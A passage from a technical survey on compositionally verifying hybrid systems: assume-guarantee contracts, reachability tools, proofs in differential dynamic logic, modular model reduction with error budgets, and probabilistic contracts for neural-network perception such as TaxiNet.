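so an engineer can analyze them separately. For a = 0.5, this limits |s| to 4 and |d| to 1.33, and therefore |x₁| to 2.67. The exact limit is 2, and the difference arises because w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ cannot both be at their maximum. The new components also no longer match the physical parts, so replacing either part would change both equations. For the pair with opposite signs and a > 0, no such change of variables exists, because its response without disturbances oscillates and two separate first-order equations cannot reproduce that.

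## Checking hybrid components with automata tools and theorem provers

A contract for a component with several modes must hold during every switch and between switches. Two kinds of tools can check such contracts. Reachability tools treat the component as a hybrid automaton and over-approximate its reachable set. Theorem provers derive the contract symbolically, and a computer checks every step.

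### Components in parallel and in sequence

Hybrid components that run in parallel restrict one another's inputs. If one component takes over from another, as when a spacecraft's docking program follows its approach program, the earlier one restricts the states in which the later one can start. In *Assume-guarantee reasoning for hierarchical hybrid systems*, Henzinger, Minea and Prabhu (2001) gave a model that lets designers nest parallel and sequential components freely, and an assume-guarantee rule that covers any mixture of the two. In their example of two cooperating robots, they show that a program that samples at discrete times can implement a high-level design with timing limits in continuous time.

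### Merging modes to find an assumption

In *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement Meets Hybrid Systems*, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues automatically find an assumption for a system made up of a plant, such as a network of water tanks, and a controller with many modes. The assumption is a coarser version of the controller, with fewer modes.

In their introductory example, the plant is x' = v, and every 10 seconds the controller chooses v = 1, 2 or 3. After 100 choices, a tool that follows each option separately must consider 3¹⁰⁰ sequences (about 5 × 10⁴⁷). Merging the three modes into one that allows any v between 1 and 3 leaves a single sequence. If x starts at zero, it is at most 3,000 after 1,000 seconds, which is enough to prove that it does not reach 4,000 in that time.

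The method has four steps:

1. Divide the controller's modes into groups and merge each group into one mode. The merged mode allows everything that any of the original modes allows, and usually more.
2. Use the tool SpaceEx to compute the reachable set of the plant with the merged controller. If this set does not touch the forbidden region, the original system is safe.
3. Otherwise, take a sequence of modes that leads to the forbidden region and follow it with the original controller. If the computed set still reaches the region, report the system as unsafe.
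4. If it does not, the merging caused the false alarm. Split one merged mode in two and return to step 2.

The controller satisfies this assumption automatically, because the merged controller can do everything the original can.

Merging modes with different equations loses some information about the state. Suppose x stays between 0 and 1 in two modes, with x' = −x in one and x' = 2 − x in the other. The rates of change lie between −1 and 0 in the first mode and between 1 and 2 in the second. The merged mode allows any rate between −1 and 2 at every x, so x no longer has to slow down as it approaches zero.

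To choose a split, the algorithm looks for the real path that follows the false alarm furthest until it can no longer continue. It then splits the merged mode at that point or the next one, if possible. The introductory example shows why the choice of split matters. Suppose the forbidden region is x between 14 and 16 at 10 seconds. The real values at that time are 10, 20 and 30, but the merged mode allows everything from 10 to 30. Separating v = 1 from the other two modes solves the problem, because x is then either 10 or between 20 and 30. Separating v = 2 does not help, because merging v = 1 and v = 3 again allows the whole range.

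Each split adds one mode, so after finitely many splits the method reaches the original controller. A "safe" verdict proves that the system is safe, but an "unsafe" verdict means only that SpaceEx would also have reported the original system as unsafe, and that system may still be safe.

Bogomolov and colleagues tested the method on networks of three or four tanks with 17 or 21 continuous variables. The controller opens and closes channels in repeating phases, and the safety property concerns the level of the last tank. The table shows six of the 36 test cases, all of them safe.

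| Tanks | Flow through an open channel | Splits | Whole system | With merged modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any value in a range | 0 | 780 s | 15 s |
| 3 | Any value in a range | 2 | 640 s | 255 s |
| 3 | Gradually approaches a target | 0 | 1,544 s | 86 s |
| 3 | Gradually approaches a target | 7 | 707 s | 2,159 s |
| 4 | Changes at a constant rate | 0 | 1,351 s | 1,319 s |
| 4 | Gradually approaches a target | 1 | 4,372 s | 3,805 s |

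The method was faster in 33 of the 36 cases, but the median speedup was only about 1.7. In the case with seven splits, the algorithm kept finding new false alarms and took three times as long as a direct check. For four tanks with flows that change over time, the method never saved more than about a quarter of the time. Merging reduces the number of branches, but SpaceEx still has to analyze all the continuous variables together. The method therefore helps much more with controllers that have many options than with a large state dimension.

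### Nonlinear components in Ariadne

Bogomolov and colleagues' method requires affine dynamics, in which the rates of change are linear functions of the state plus an input. The open-source tool Ariadne also handles nonlinear equations, and *Assume–guarantee verification of nonlinear hybrid systems with Ariadne* (Benvenuti, Bresolin and colleagues, 2014) uses it to check contracts.

*Assume-Guarantee verification of Hybrid Systems in ARIADNE* (Bresolin and Villa, 2009) describes a procedure in which the user writes the assumption as a second automaton that generates the permitted inputs. Ariadne analyzes this automaton together with the component and checks whether all reachable outputs satisfy the guarantee.

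Ariadne computes two approximations of a component's reachable states. The outer approximation contains every reachable state, so it can prove that the guarantee holds. In the lower approximation, every point lies within a distance ε of a reachable state, so if a point violates the guarantee by more than ε, the real component violates it too. Ariadne can therefore prove that a component is unsafe, which a tool that computes only outer approximations cannot do. If neither approximation settles the question, Ariadne repeats the calculation on a finer grid.

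Bresolin and Villa's example is a water tank with a valve that takes time to open and close. The water level must stay between 5.25 and 8.25 meters. On the first two grids, the outer approximation crossed these limits and the lower approximation did not. The third grid, whose cells were a quarter as wide in each direction as the first grid's, was fine enough to prove the property.

Ariadne can also check whether a new component can replace an old one. It takes a lower approximation of the old component's outputs, removes a border of width ε and tests whether the new outputs lie inside what remains. This test is reliable if the old outputs form a single interval, but it can miss gaps. Suppose the old component produces values from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, and ε is 0.1. A valid lower approximation can cover everything from 0 to 2, because every point in the gap is within 0.05 of a real output.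 The test could then accept a new component that outputs 1.05, a value the old one never produces.

The test also compares only the values of the outputs, not how quickly they change. A new component's outputs could stay within the old range but change much faster, which might matter to a neighboring component that relies on recent measurements.

### What a proof in differential dynamic logic is

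Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for precise statements about programs that contain differential equations. A command in such a program may set a variable, choose any value within limits or let the state follow a differential equation for some time. The formula

φ → [α]ψ

means that if φ holds at the start, then ψ holds after every possible run of the program α.

A proof uses fixed rules, one for each kind of command, to break the formula into simpler ones until only arithmetic remains. For a repeating program, the proof also needs an inductive invariant. The theorem prover KeYmaera X finds some of these proofs automatically; for others, the user chooses steps. A small core program checks each step, so a mistake in the rest of the software cannot make KeYmaera X accept a false formula.

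Parameters can remain symbols in such a proof. For example, an obstacle that moves at any speed from 0 to S covers a distance of at most ST in time T. One proof establishes this for every S and T, whereas a reachability tool typically computes sets for particular numbers. The proof also covers any number of control cycles, and there is no computed set that grows from cycle to cycle.

### Components, ports and connections

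Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016), in *A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification*, introduced a method for proving a system safe from dL proofs of its components. They extended it in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification* (2018). Each component has a controller that acts instantly, differential equations that describe what happens between control actions, and ports for inputs and outputs. The method has four steps:

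1. Write an assumption for each input port, a guarantee for each output port and a safety property for each component.
2. Prove that each component satisfies its contract. In this proof, the input may be any value that meets the assumption.
3. For each connection, prove that the guarantee of the output port implies the assumption of the input port.
4. Apply a theorem that the connected system satisfies all the components' guarantees and safety properties.

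For example, a cruise controller that requests speeds from 0 to 70 is compatible with an actuator that accepts speeds from 0 to 100. They would not be compatible if the two ranges were swapped.

KeYmaera X does the last step by building a proof for the whole system from the existing proofs. For each component's contract, it deletes all commands that cannot affect that contract. It then uses the compatibility proof to replace each incoming message with an arbitrary value that meets the assumption. The remaining formula is the one the user has already proved for that component. The core program checks this construction like any other proof, so users do not have to trust anything new.

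Components can also depend on each other. In the cruise-control example, the controller reads the car's current speed and the actuator reads the controller's target speed. The components exchange values only at separate instants, so induction over the control cycles justifies the circular reasoning.

The same feature limits what the method can describe, because the differential equations of one component cannot contain a variable that changes continuously in another. In an example from Müller and colleagues, robots may drive on their own but may not push each other. Two cars that measure each other's positions can be separate components, but two rooms that share a wall can be separate only if the model treats each room's temperature as constant for the other between measurements.

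The 2016 version covers every order in which the controllers might run, which is 3,628,800 orders for ten components. In the 2018 version, communication happens after all controllers have run, so their order does not matter.

### Limits on range, change and rate

The 2016 version allows only contracts that keep a value within a fixed range. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues compare such contracts with two more flexible forms in *A Benchmark for Component-based Hybrid Systems Safety Verification*. A change contract limits the difference between consecutive values, however much time has passed. A rate contract, which they call a delay contract, makes this limit depend on the time between the two values.

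Their train-control example uses a change contract. A radio controller sends the train a position m, the end of its permitted track, and a maximum speed d for passing that point. The previous values are m⁻ and d⁻, and B is the train's braking power. New values must satisfy

(d⁻)² − d² ≤ 2B(m − m⁻).

If the controller lowers the speed limit, it must therefore move the end of the track far enough ahead for the train to brake. Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 meters per second with a braking power of 1 meter per second squared requires at least 150 more meters. The time between the two messages does not matter.

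Time does matter for a robot that has to avoid a moving obstacle. In the benchmark, the robot drives along curves in a plane and must never touch the obstacle while moving. With a fixed-range contract, the obstacle stays in a known area and the robot must stay out of that area entirely. With a rate contract, the obstacle may go anywhere, but between measurements it moves no further than

S(t − t⁻),

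where S is its maximum speed and t − t⁻ is the time between the measurements.

Let s be the robot's current speed, A its maximum acceleration, B its braking power and ε the longest time between control actions. The robot may choose a new acceleration and curve only if its distance to the obstacle exceeds

s²/(2B) + Ss/B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + S)).

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can move while the robot brakes. The last term allows for the robot accelerating until the next control action. For s = 2, S = 1, A = 1, B = 2 and ε = 0.1, in meters and seconds, the required distance is 1 + 1 + 0.46 = 2.46 meters. With the fixed-range contract, the robot needs only 1.31 meters to the edge of the obstacle's area, but it cannot enter the area even when the obstacle is at the far end.

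If the robot measures the obstacle's position exactly, the compatibility check is trivial, because the obstacle guarantees the same limit on its movement as the robot assumes. If each measurement can be wrong by up to Λ, the check fails, because two consecutive errors can point in opposite directions and the measured position can change by up to S(t − t⁻) + 2Λ. The engineer then has to weaken the robot's assumption, adjust its controller and prove its contract again. The robot must also stay more than Λ away from the measured position, because the obstacle may be up to Λ closer than measured.

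Contracts can also fail because an inequality points the wrong way. In an adaptive cruise-control example, a car must not hit the car ahead. The following car needs a lower limit on how far the leading car has moved forward, which Müller and colleagues give as the leading car's average speed multiplied by the elapsed time. The benchmark paper prints this as an upper limit. That contract would allow the leading car to suddenly jump backward, so the proof could not succeed.

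### Proof effort

Müller and colleagues proved four systems safe both as a whole and component by component. The remote-controlled robot in the table is a simpler version of the robot example, in which the robot moves along a line and receives suggested speeds. The component times include checking compatibility and constructing the proof for the whole system.

| System | Time, whole | Time, by components | Manual steps, whole | Manual steps, by components |
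|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 1,934 s | 189 s | 0 | 0 |
| Train control | 15,306 s | 914 s | 0 | 0 |
| Robot and obstacle in a plane | 902 s | 718 s | 96 | 31 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 568 s | 753 s | 131 | 50 |

(For train control, the paper prints a total of 873 seconds, but the listed parts add up to 914.)

Proving components separately made the two fully automatic proofs 10 and 17 times faster. A model of the whole system runs one controller after another, so the prover has to consider every combination of their choices, which separate proofs avoid. The cruise-control proof took a third longer when split into components. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the system's small size and to the variables the method adds to track time and earlier values. The proof for the whole system could also use tricks that reduce the number of variables.

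The reduction in manual steps may be more useful in practice, because those steps take an expert's time. However, the table leaves out the work of dividing the system and writing the contracts, and the original researchers had designed three of the four systems as a whole. Müller and colleagues consider it an open question whether people find it easier to start from components.

### Adding components one at a time

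The 2016 method combines all components at once, because combining two and then adding a third does not cover every order in which the three controllers can run. *Compositional proofs in differential dynamic logic dL* (Lunel, Boyer and Talpin, 2017) defines a parallel composition that gives the same result regardless of the order in which components are added. At each step, the combined system either runs one of the controllers or lets time pass for all components at once.

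Both components' guarantees still hold in the combined system if the components do not change the same variable and neither guarantee mentions a variable that the other component changes. If one component sets x to 10 and the other sets it to 100, a proof that x never exceeds 15 is valid for the first component alone but not for both together.

As stated, these conditions are too weak for continuous components. For example, one component could be x' = 1 with the guarantee x ≥ 0, and a second could be y' = x with the guarantee y = 0, where both variables start at zero. On its own, the second component treats x as a constant, so y stays at zero and its guarantee holds. All of the conditions hold too. But in the combined system x = t, so y grows as t²/2. The proof of the second guarantee relied on x staying at zero, and the conditions do not require checking this.

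In *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems*, Lunel, Mitsch and colleagues add a check that each component preserves what the other assumes, which rules out this example. They also require that the longest time between a controller's actions not exceed the longest time the plant stays safe without control.

In one example, the water level in a tank has to stay between 3 and 7. The controller acts at least every 0.05 seconds, opening the inlet when the level falls to 3.5 and closing it when the level rises to 6.5. The proof for the tank allows 0.2 seconds without control, during which the level changes by at most 0.15, well below the margin of 0.5. If several controllers share a processor, their running times add up, so the plants have to stay safe for longer without control.

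### Components that send messages

In Müller and colleagues' methods, all components exchange values at the same instants. But real cars and robots run their controllers at different times, and messages can get lost. Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer (2023), in *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs*, extend dL with commands to send and receive messages and with programs that run truly in parallel. A program's contract can refer to its message history. If the incoming messages have met the assumption so far, the program's next message must meet the commitment.

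Their example is a convoy of two cars. The leading car may drive at any speed from 0 to V and tells the following car when it changes speed, but these messages may get lost. Messages with the leading car's position arrive at least every ε seconds. If the last measured distance d is more than εV, the following car can safely adopt any speed it receives, because it cannot cover that distance before the next position message. Otherwise, the following car has to drive slower than d/ε. For V = 30 meters a second and ε = 0.5 seconds, the threshold is 15 meters, and at a distance of 12 meters the speed must stay below 24 meters a second.

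The following car must also refuse requests to speed up when the last known distance was too short, even if the leading car is driving fast enough, because the leading car might slow down immediately afterwards and the message about this could get lost. Brieger and colleagues prove that the cars never collide. The two programs cannot share changing variables, so this logic does not allow direct continuous coupling between components either.

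### Choosing between the tools

The tools differ most in who has to find the contract and in which equations they can handle.

| | Merged modes in SpaceEx | Ariadne | Component proofs in KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Affine | Nonlinear | Nonlinear, without continuous coupling between components |
| Source of the contract | The tool derives the assumption from the controller | The user | The user |
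| Automation | Full, after a choice of which modes to merge first | Full, once the user supplies the contract | Full for simple systems; up to 50 manual steps in the examples |
| Components in the examples | A controller and a tank network | One tank with its controller | Two or three |

Merging modes is the natural first choice for a controller with many similar options and a plant with fixed parameters, because it requires no contract and can be much faster. A theorem prover is more suitable if the parameters are unknown or the proof has to cover unlimited time. It can also reduce the state dimension, because the proof for a robot contains only a limit on how the obstacle moves, not the obstacle's equations. But someone has to find a limit that is true of the obstacle and strong enough for the robot's proof.

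None of these examples shows that the methods work for many components. The networks with thousands of variables in the previous section had no modes, and the largest hybrid example here has four tanks, a controller and 21 continuous variables. The composition theorem in dL can in principle cover any number of components. Reusing one proved component many times would save the most work, but the published measurements do not include such a case.

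## Reducing each component and adding up the errors

Splitting a system into components does not make each component small, since a single one may still have thousands of state variables. An engineer can combine the two methods in four steps:

1. Divide the system into components and list the interface variables of each.
2. Reduce each component separately, keeping all of its interface inputs and outputs.
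3. Bound the output error for every input that the component's contract allows, and add this bound to the contract.
4. Connect the reduced components in the same way as the originals and verify the result, allowing for the errors.

The third step widens the ranges in the contracts. In the earlier example of two variables with coupling a and disturbances of at most 1, each variable needed a range of 1/(1 − a). Suppose each variable is now the output of a reduced component, and the true output may differ from it by up to e. The neighbor must tolerate the true output, so the required range becomes (1 + e)/(1 − a). For e = 0.1, the range grows from 2 to 2.2 if a = 0.5, and from 10 to 11 if a = 0.9. The contract search by Ghasemi and colleagues could in principle include such errors, because it already treats coupling as a bounded disturbance.

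### What separate reduction preserves

Reducing the whole system at once usually gives a more accurate model of a given size, but each new coordinate may mix variables from every component. Janssen, Besselink and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Model Reduction of Interconnected Systems*, point out that this mixing destroys the structure of the connections. Other methods preserve the structure but still need a model of the entire system.

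If components are reduced separately, a team that changes one has to reduce only that one again. Teams can also use different methods for different components. Standard methods for solving a Lyapunov equation take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, so reducing ten components with 1,000 variables each takes about a hundredth of the time needed for one system with 10,000.

Preserving structure can make a reduced model much less accurate. *Interface-Preserving H∞ Model Reduction of Network Systems* compares methods on a thermal model of a processor with 65,566 state variables and 30 functional units, each with its own heat input and temperature output. With 60 states, balanced truncation of the whole model had an error of 0.29%. A method that kept every unit's input and output, and made each remaining state the average temperature of a region, had an error of 38.8% and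 needed 6,402 states to reach 1.38%.

Part of this gap comes from requiring each state to have a physical meaning. Separate reduction does not require that, because it can mix variables freely inside a component.

### Errors in loops and chains

Suppose two components form a loop, each with gain a, and each reduced model has a local error of at most e. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the true and reduced outputs in the connected system. The reduced model of the first component contributes up to e to d₁. Its input is also wrong by d₂, which contributes up to a|d₂|. The same holds for the second component, so

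|d₁| ≤ a|d₂| + e,  |d₂| ≤ a|d₁| + e.

If a is less than 1, substituting one inequality into the other gives a limit of e/(1 − a) for both errors. In a chain, each component passes on the error it receives, multiplied by its gain g, and adds its own. After N components, the error is at most

e(1 + g + g² + … + g^(N−1)) = e(g^N − 1)/(g − 1),

or Ne if g = 1.

| Gain of each component | Loop of two components | Chain of 50 components |
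|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2e | 2e |
| 0.9 | 10e | about 10e |
| 1 | no limit | 50e |
| 1.1 | no limit | about 1,160e |

The limits for small gains agree because an error that keeps circulating in a loop behaves like an error in an endless chain.

For a nonlinear component, the gain must bound the difference between two outputs relative to the difference between their inputs, which is a stronger requirement than bounding the size of the output. The gain and the error must also use the same measure, such as peak size or energy.

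The local error bound e must hold for the signals that occur in the connected system, and it usually grows with the size of those signals. If the error is up to ε times the size of the input, the range in the two-variable example becomes 1/(1 − a − ε). For a = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the range doubles from 10 to 20, and for ε = 0.1 or more, no range works.

These limits are all worst cases. The errors can cancel if the coupling between two components has opposite signs in the two directions. If the reduction errors act like the disturbances in the earlier two-variable examples, then for a = 0.9 the total can approach 10e with equal signs but only 1.26e with opposite signs. In a chain with a gain of 1, 50 errors of size e with independent random signs typically add up to about 7e instead of 50e. But a safety proof cannot assume random signs, because some allowed input may make all the errors add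 up.

The thermal model shows how loose a worst-case error bound can be. One bound in that study multiplies three gains: from the input to the discarded part of the model, within that part, and from there to the output. This bound was 14 times the true error with 60 states and 60 times the true error with 6,402 states, because the three worst cases did not occur together.

### Why a component's own error is not enough

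An error that looks small in a separate component can have a large effect on the whole system. Take the two-state system from the section on balanced truncation, whose steady output is 2.2 for a constant input of 1, and feed back k times its output, so that u = ky + w for an outside input w. The steady response of the loop to w = 1 is

2.2/(1 − 2.2k).

For k = 0.4, this is 18.3. The one-state model from balanced truncation has a steady output of 2.0 on its own and 10 in the loop, so the loop increases the error from 0.2 to 8.3.

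The one-state model from moment matching does much better here. On its own it is about equally accurate, but it has zero error for constant inputs, which this loop amplifies most. The largest error gain of the whole loop is therefore only about 0.25. We could not tell from the component alone that constant inputs matter so much.

For k = 0.48, the original loop is unstable because 0.48 × 2.2 is greater than 1, but the loop with the balanced-truncation model is stable. Anyone who examined only the reduced loop would conclude that the output stays bounded. Adding the error bound to the reduced model's gain and multiplying by k gives 0.48 × (2.0 + 0.2) ≈ 1.06, so a small-gain check would correctly be inconclusive.

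### From an overall requirement to error budgets

Janssen and colleagues start with the required accuracy of the whole linear system and calculate how much error each component may have. If only one component with a single input and output has an error E at some frequency, the error of the whole system is

PEQ/(1 − LE).

Q is how strongly the outside input reaches the component, P is how strongly the component's output affects the final output, and L is how strongly an error in the component's output returns to its input. In the feedback example with k = 0.4, P and Q are both 8.3 and L is 3.3. A component with small P and Q can have a large error without much effect, provided LE is also small.

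For several components, the formula uses matrices. At each frequency, the method searches for the largest component error allowances that keep the overall error within its limit, however the component errors combine. It alternates between two optimization problems, one that enlarges the allowances and one that adjusts scaling factors to make the test of that limit less conservative. Each team can then use any reduction method that keeps the error within its component's allowance.

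Janssen and colleagues tested this on three connected beams with 200, 84 and 120 states. The input was a force on the middle beam, and the output was the displacement of one of the others. At each frequency, the overall error could be at most 10% of the response or 5 × 10⁻⁷ meters per newton, whichever was larger. The method reduced the beams to 19, 17 and 15 states, for a total of 51 instead of 404.

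How best to divide the allowance is an open problem. In the chain of 50 components with a gain of 1.1, later components multiply an error in the first one by about 107. If every component may contribute equally to a total error of D, the last may have an error of D/50 but the first only about D/5,300. An equal division may still waste part of the allowance, because removing one more state can raise a component's error from well below its limit to above it.

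### A power grid with 1,305 states

In *Modular Model Order Reduction for Inverter-Based Power Systems with Stability and Accuracy*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a modified version of a standard test grid with 118 connection points. They kept a small study area with 34 states at full size and reduced two neighboring areas, one from 367 states to 61 and the other from 904 to 48, which cut the whole grid from 1,305 states to 143. They reduced the larger area using only its measured frequency response, as a grid operator might if a manufacturer kept its equations secret.

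They allowed an overall error of 25% of the response at each frequency, plus 0.01. The actual errors were much smaller. After a 3% change in one inverter's power setting, the reduced model's power output differed from the original model's by less than 0.004%. The reduced model took 0.13 seconds to simulate one second, compared with 5.78 seconds for the full linear model.

The budgets were very conservative. With three reduction methods, the two areas used between 48% and 93% of their budgets, but the whole grid used only 2% to 7% of its budget. Much smaller models might therefore have met the requirement for the whole grid, although the method could not guarantee it.

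Zhang and colleagues also fitted simplified models to the two areas with a widely used method that ignores the budgets. Each simplified model was stable alone, but the connected grid model was unstable even though the original grid is stable. The theorem rules out this instability if all areas stay within their budgets.

The guarantee requires the original connected system to be linear and stable, so Zhang and colleagues linearized the grid around one operating point. The budgets must also hold at every frequency, but Zhang and colleagues checked only 1,000 frequencies, as Janssen and colleagues did for the beams. A narrow resonance between two of these could violate the budget. The budgets limit the energy gain of the error, but a safety proof would also need a limit on the error at each instant.

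### Peak errors from simulation functions

Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, bound the error at each instant, and their theory also covers nonlinear components. Each component has a simulation function Vᵢ that bounds its output error. In the simplest case, it satisfies

Vᵢ' ≤ −λᵢVᵢ + ρᵢ|ûᵢ| + Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ,

where ûᵢ is the reduced component's control input. The first term makes old errors die away, the second limits the new error from the reduction, and the sum limits the errors that arrive from neighbors.

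If every eigenvalue of the matrix with entries γᵢⱼ/λᵢ is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the largest of the suitably weighted functions Vᵢ is a simulation function for the whole system. This small-gain condition always holds if the connections form no loops.

Here every input of the reduced component must have a matching input of the real one. This suits controller design, because the engineer can choose the real input, but a safety proof against disturbances requires a matching reduced input for every real input.

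In Rungger and Zamani's example, four linear components with ten variables in total form a network with feedback, and each component reduces to one variable. Two of the outputs have to stay inside a square ring one unit wide and keep visiting three targets. Rungger and Zamani designed a controller for the four-variable model because their software could not handle all ten variables. They report that the outputs of the ten-variable and four-variable systems differ by at most 0.85.

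The error bound of 0.85 needs a correction. The paper gives a coupling strength of 0.5, but the largest eigenvalue it reports, 0.19, matches a strength of 0.2. For 0.5, the eigenvalue is about 0.48, which still satisfies the condition, but the error bound rises to about 1.3. Even 0.85 is too large for a ring one unit wide, because subtracting it from both sides leaves nothing of the ring.

Rungger and Zamani also describe a sharper calculation that keeps a separate limit for each component. With a strength of 0.5 and the paper's other constants, it gives limits of about 0.28 and 0.26 for the two outputs in the ring. These limits leave the narrowed ring about 0.4 wide, so the approach can work.

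The simulation functions that Samari and colleagues build from recordings have no term for errors from neighbors, so using their models as components would require extending the method.

### Components that switch modes

Neither theory covers components whose own state triggers a switch. A tiny error can determine whether such a component switches, so it may have no finite gain from input differences to output differences.

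Accumulated errors also widen the guards. Suppose the earlier thermostat, with its guards at 19 and 21 degrees, reads the temperature through a chain of 50 reduced components, each with a gain of 0.9 and a local error of 0.1 degrees. The total error is almost 1 degree, so the enlarged guards nearly meet at 20. The analysis must then include many rapid switches that the real thermostat would never make.

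It is often better to keep the switching components at full size and reduce only the linear ones. A reachability tool can then treat the error in each reduced component's output as an extra disturbance, which can take any value up to the component's peak error bound. The bound compares the full and reduced models under the same input, so it holds whatever the switching components do, as long as their signals stay in the assumed range. The proof therefore does not require a gain for the switching components, but their reachable sets must still avoid the forbidden region when the extra disturbances are included.

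## Verifying systems with neural-network components piece by piece

A camera-based neural network is hard to verify as a component because nobody can write down its correct output for every image. For example, TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers airplanes along taxiways, takes an image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the airplane's heading and distance from the center line. The correct output is the airplane's true position, but no formula defines which images belong to which position in every kind of light and weather. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that goals such as "do not harm humans" are too vague to formalize, and single pixels and neuron activations have no meaning that a specification could use.

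A contract can instead compare the network's estimate with the true state, for example by requiring the estimated distance to be within half a meter of the true distance. Such a contract covers the camera, the surroundings and the network together. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes two requirements for a "perception contract". The contract must allow everything the real perception does, at least in some part of the environment, and the rest of the system must stay safe under any perception behavior the contract allows.

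Engineers can prove the second requirement with ordinary verification tools. The first depends on the real world, so they have to measure it, assume it or enforce it during operation. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of published guarantees, found that many analyses seem to assume accurate sensing without stating it, and that explicit assumptions about neural networks are rare.

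### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) works out what TaxiNet has to get right, without analyzing the network. The airplane must stay within 8 meters of the center line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest model, the airplane has three positions (left, center and right) and three headings, and at each step the controller steers it straight, left or right.

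The method has three steps:

1. Check that the controller keeps the airplane safe if every estimate is correct.
2. Let the estimates take any values, and find all sequences of estimates that can lead to a violation.
3. Exclude these sequences. The remaining ones form the weakest assumption, which allows every network that would keep the system safe.

Suppose the airplane is in the center and heading straight, but the network estimates that it is heading left. The controller turns right, and the airplane moves to the right-hand position, heading right. It now has to turn left, and three of the nine possible estimates produce that command. One of them places the airplane in the center but gives the correct heading, and another gives the correct position but the wrong heading. The assumption allows both errors because the controller still turns left.

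The assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and airplane. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709. Computing the assumption then takes 82 seconds.

The next step in the basic assume-guarantee rule would be to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they monitor the assumption during operation, and the system stops if the next estimate would violate it. The resulting safety proof holds for any network, however inaccurate, as long as stopping is safe and the model of the airplane is correct.

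The proof relies heavily on that model. The monitor receives only the estimates, but it also encodes where the airplane started and which command each estimate produces. Since the model contains no disturbances, this is enough to calculate the airplane's position. The assumption has exactly one state for each combination of position and heading that the airplane can safely reach, or 3n − 2 states for n positions. If a gust of wind moved the real airplane, the calculated position would be wrong and the guarantee would no longer hold.

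The probability that the monitor stops the airplane is estimated from test images. It approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The paper's probabilities imply a 7.7% chance of a stop within the first two camera readings. This is mainly because the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one 30% of the time, and its next estimate, after the resulting turn, is unacceptable about a quarter of the time.

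### Measuring how often perception is good enough

A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), replaces the camera and network with a table of error probabilities measured on 11,108 images. For example, the network correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images with a straight heading, so the table lists a 67.5% probability of a correct classification for that heading. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the airplane leaves the taxiway or turns too far. This takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, because the size of the table does not depend on the size of the network.

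The airplane model in this study has five positions. Its published probabilities imply about a 1% chance that the airplane turns too far within the first two steps.

The system is safer if it rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived rules for detecting such images from the activity of the network's neurons. About 82% of images pass, and on these the network's accuracy rises from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row.

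PRISM's calculation is exact for the model, but the resulting probability is an estimate. It depends on the test images being representative and on conditions staying the same. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent and draws new errors at every step, although consecutive images of the same shadow may well cause the same mistake.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but within two hours they could do so only for a horizon of four. The intervals assign zero probability to errors that never occurred in the data. For example, when the airplane was on the far left, the network never placed it to the right of the center line. But the data included only 398 images of that case, so at 95% confidence the true error rate could be as high as 0.75%.

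*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) relaxes the assumption that conditions stay the same. It uses a separate table for each environment condition and a proof rule that bounds the probability of an error however the conditions vary. The tables still come from recorded data.

### Adding and multiplying failure probabilities

Suppose a car's perception system meets its contract on 95% of trips and its brakes meet theirs on 99%. If failures are independent, both contracts hold on 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05% of trips. Without independence, both hold on at least 94% of trips, because at most 5% + 1% = 6% of trips have a failure. The minimum occurs if the two failures never happen on the same trip. If the brakes fail only when perception also fails, both contracts hold on 95% of trips.

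Assuming independence makes little difference here, but it matters more with many components. If 50 components each work 99% of the time, multiplying their probabilities gives a 60.5% chance that they all work, while adding their failure probabilities gives a worst case of 50%.

Whether failures are independent matters most when components back each other up. Suppose two sensors each fail 1% of the time and the car needs only one of them. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01%, but if fog stops both from working, that probability can be 1%. If 17.9% of TaxiNet's images fail the check independently, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If all the failures come from weather that lasts for the whole taxi run, the chance is 17.9%.

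The same problem arises over time. Suppose perception violates its contract on one image in 1,000, and the camera takes ten images a second. The probability of at least one violation in a minute is 45% if the errors are independent. If they are not, it can range from 0.1%, when the errors all occur in the same minutes, to 60%. A contract for a whole trip therefore needs evidence about whole trips, or a very low error rate per image.

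### Combining tests, proofs and manufacturers' guarantees

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) attaches a probability to each contract and combines the contracts using the worst-case sum. Evidence for a contract can come from simulated tests, proofs in the theorem prover Lean, or assumptions such as a manufacturer's specifications. Tests give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, with a confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if repeated.

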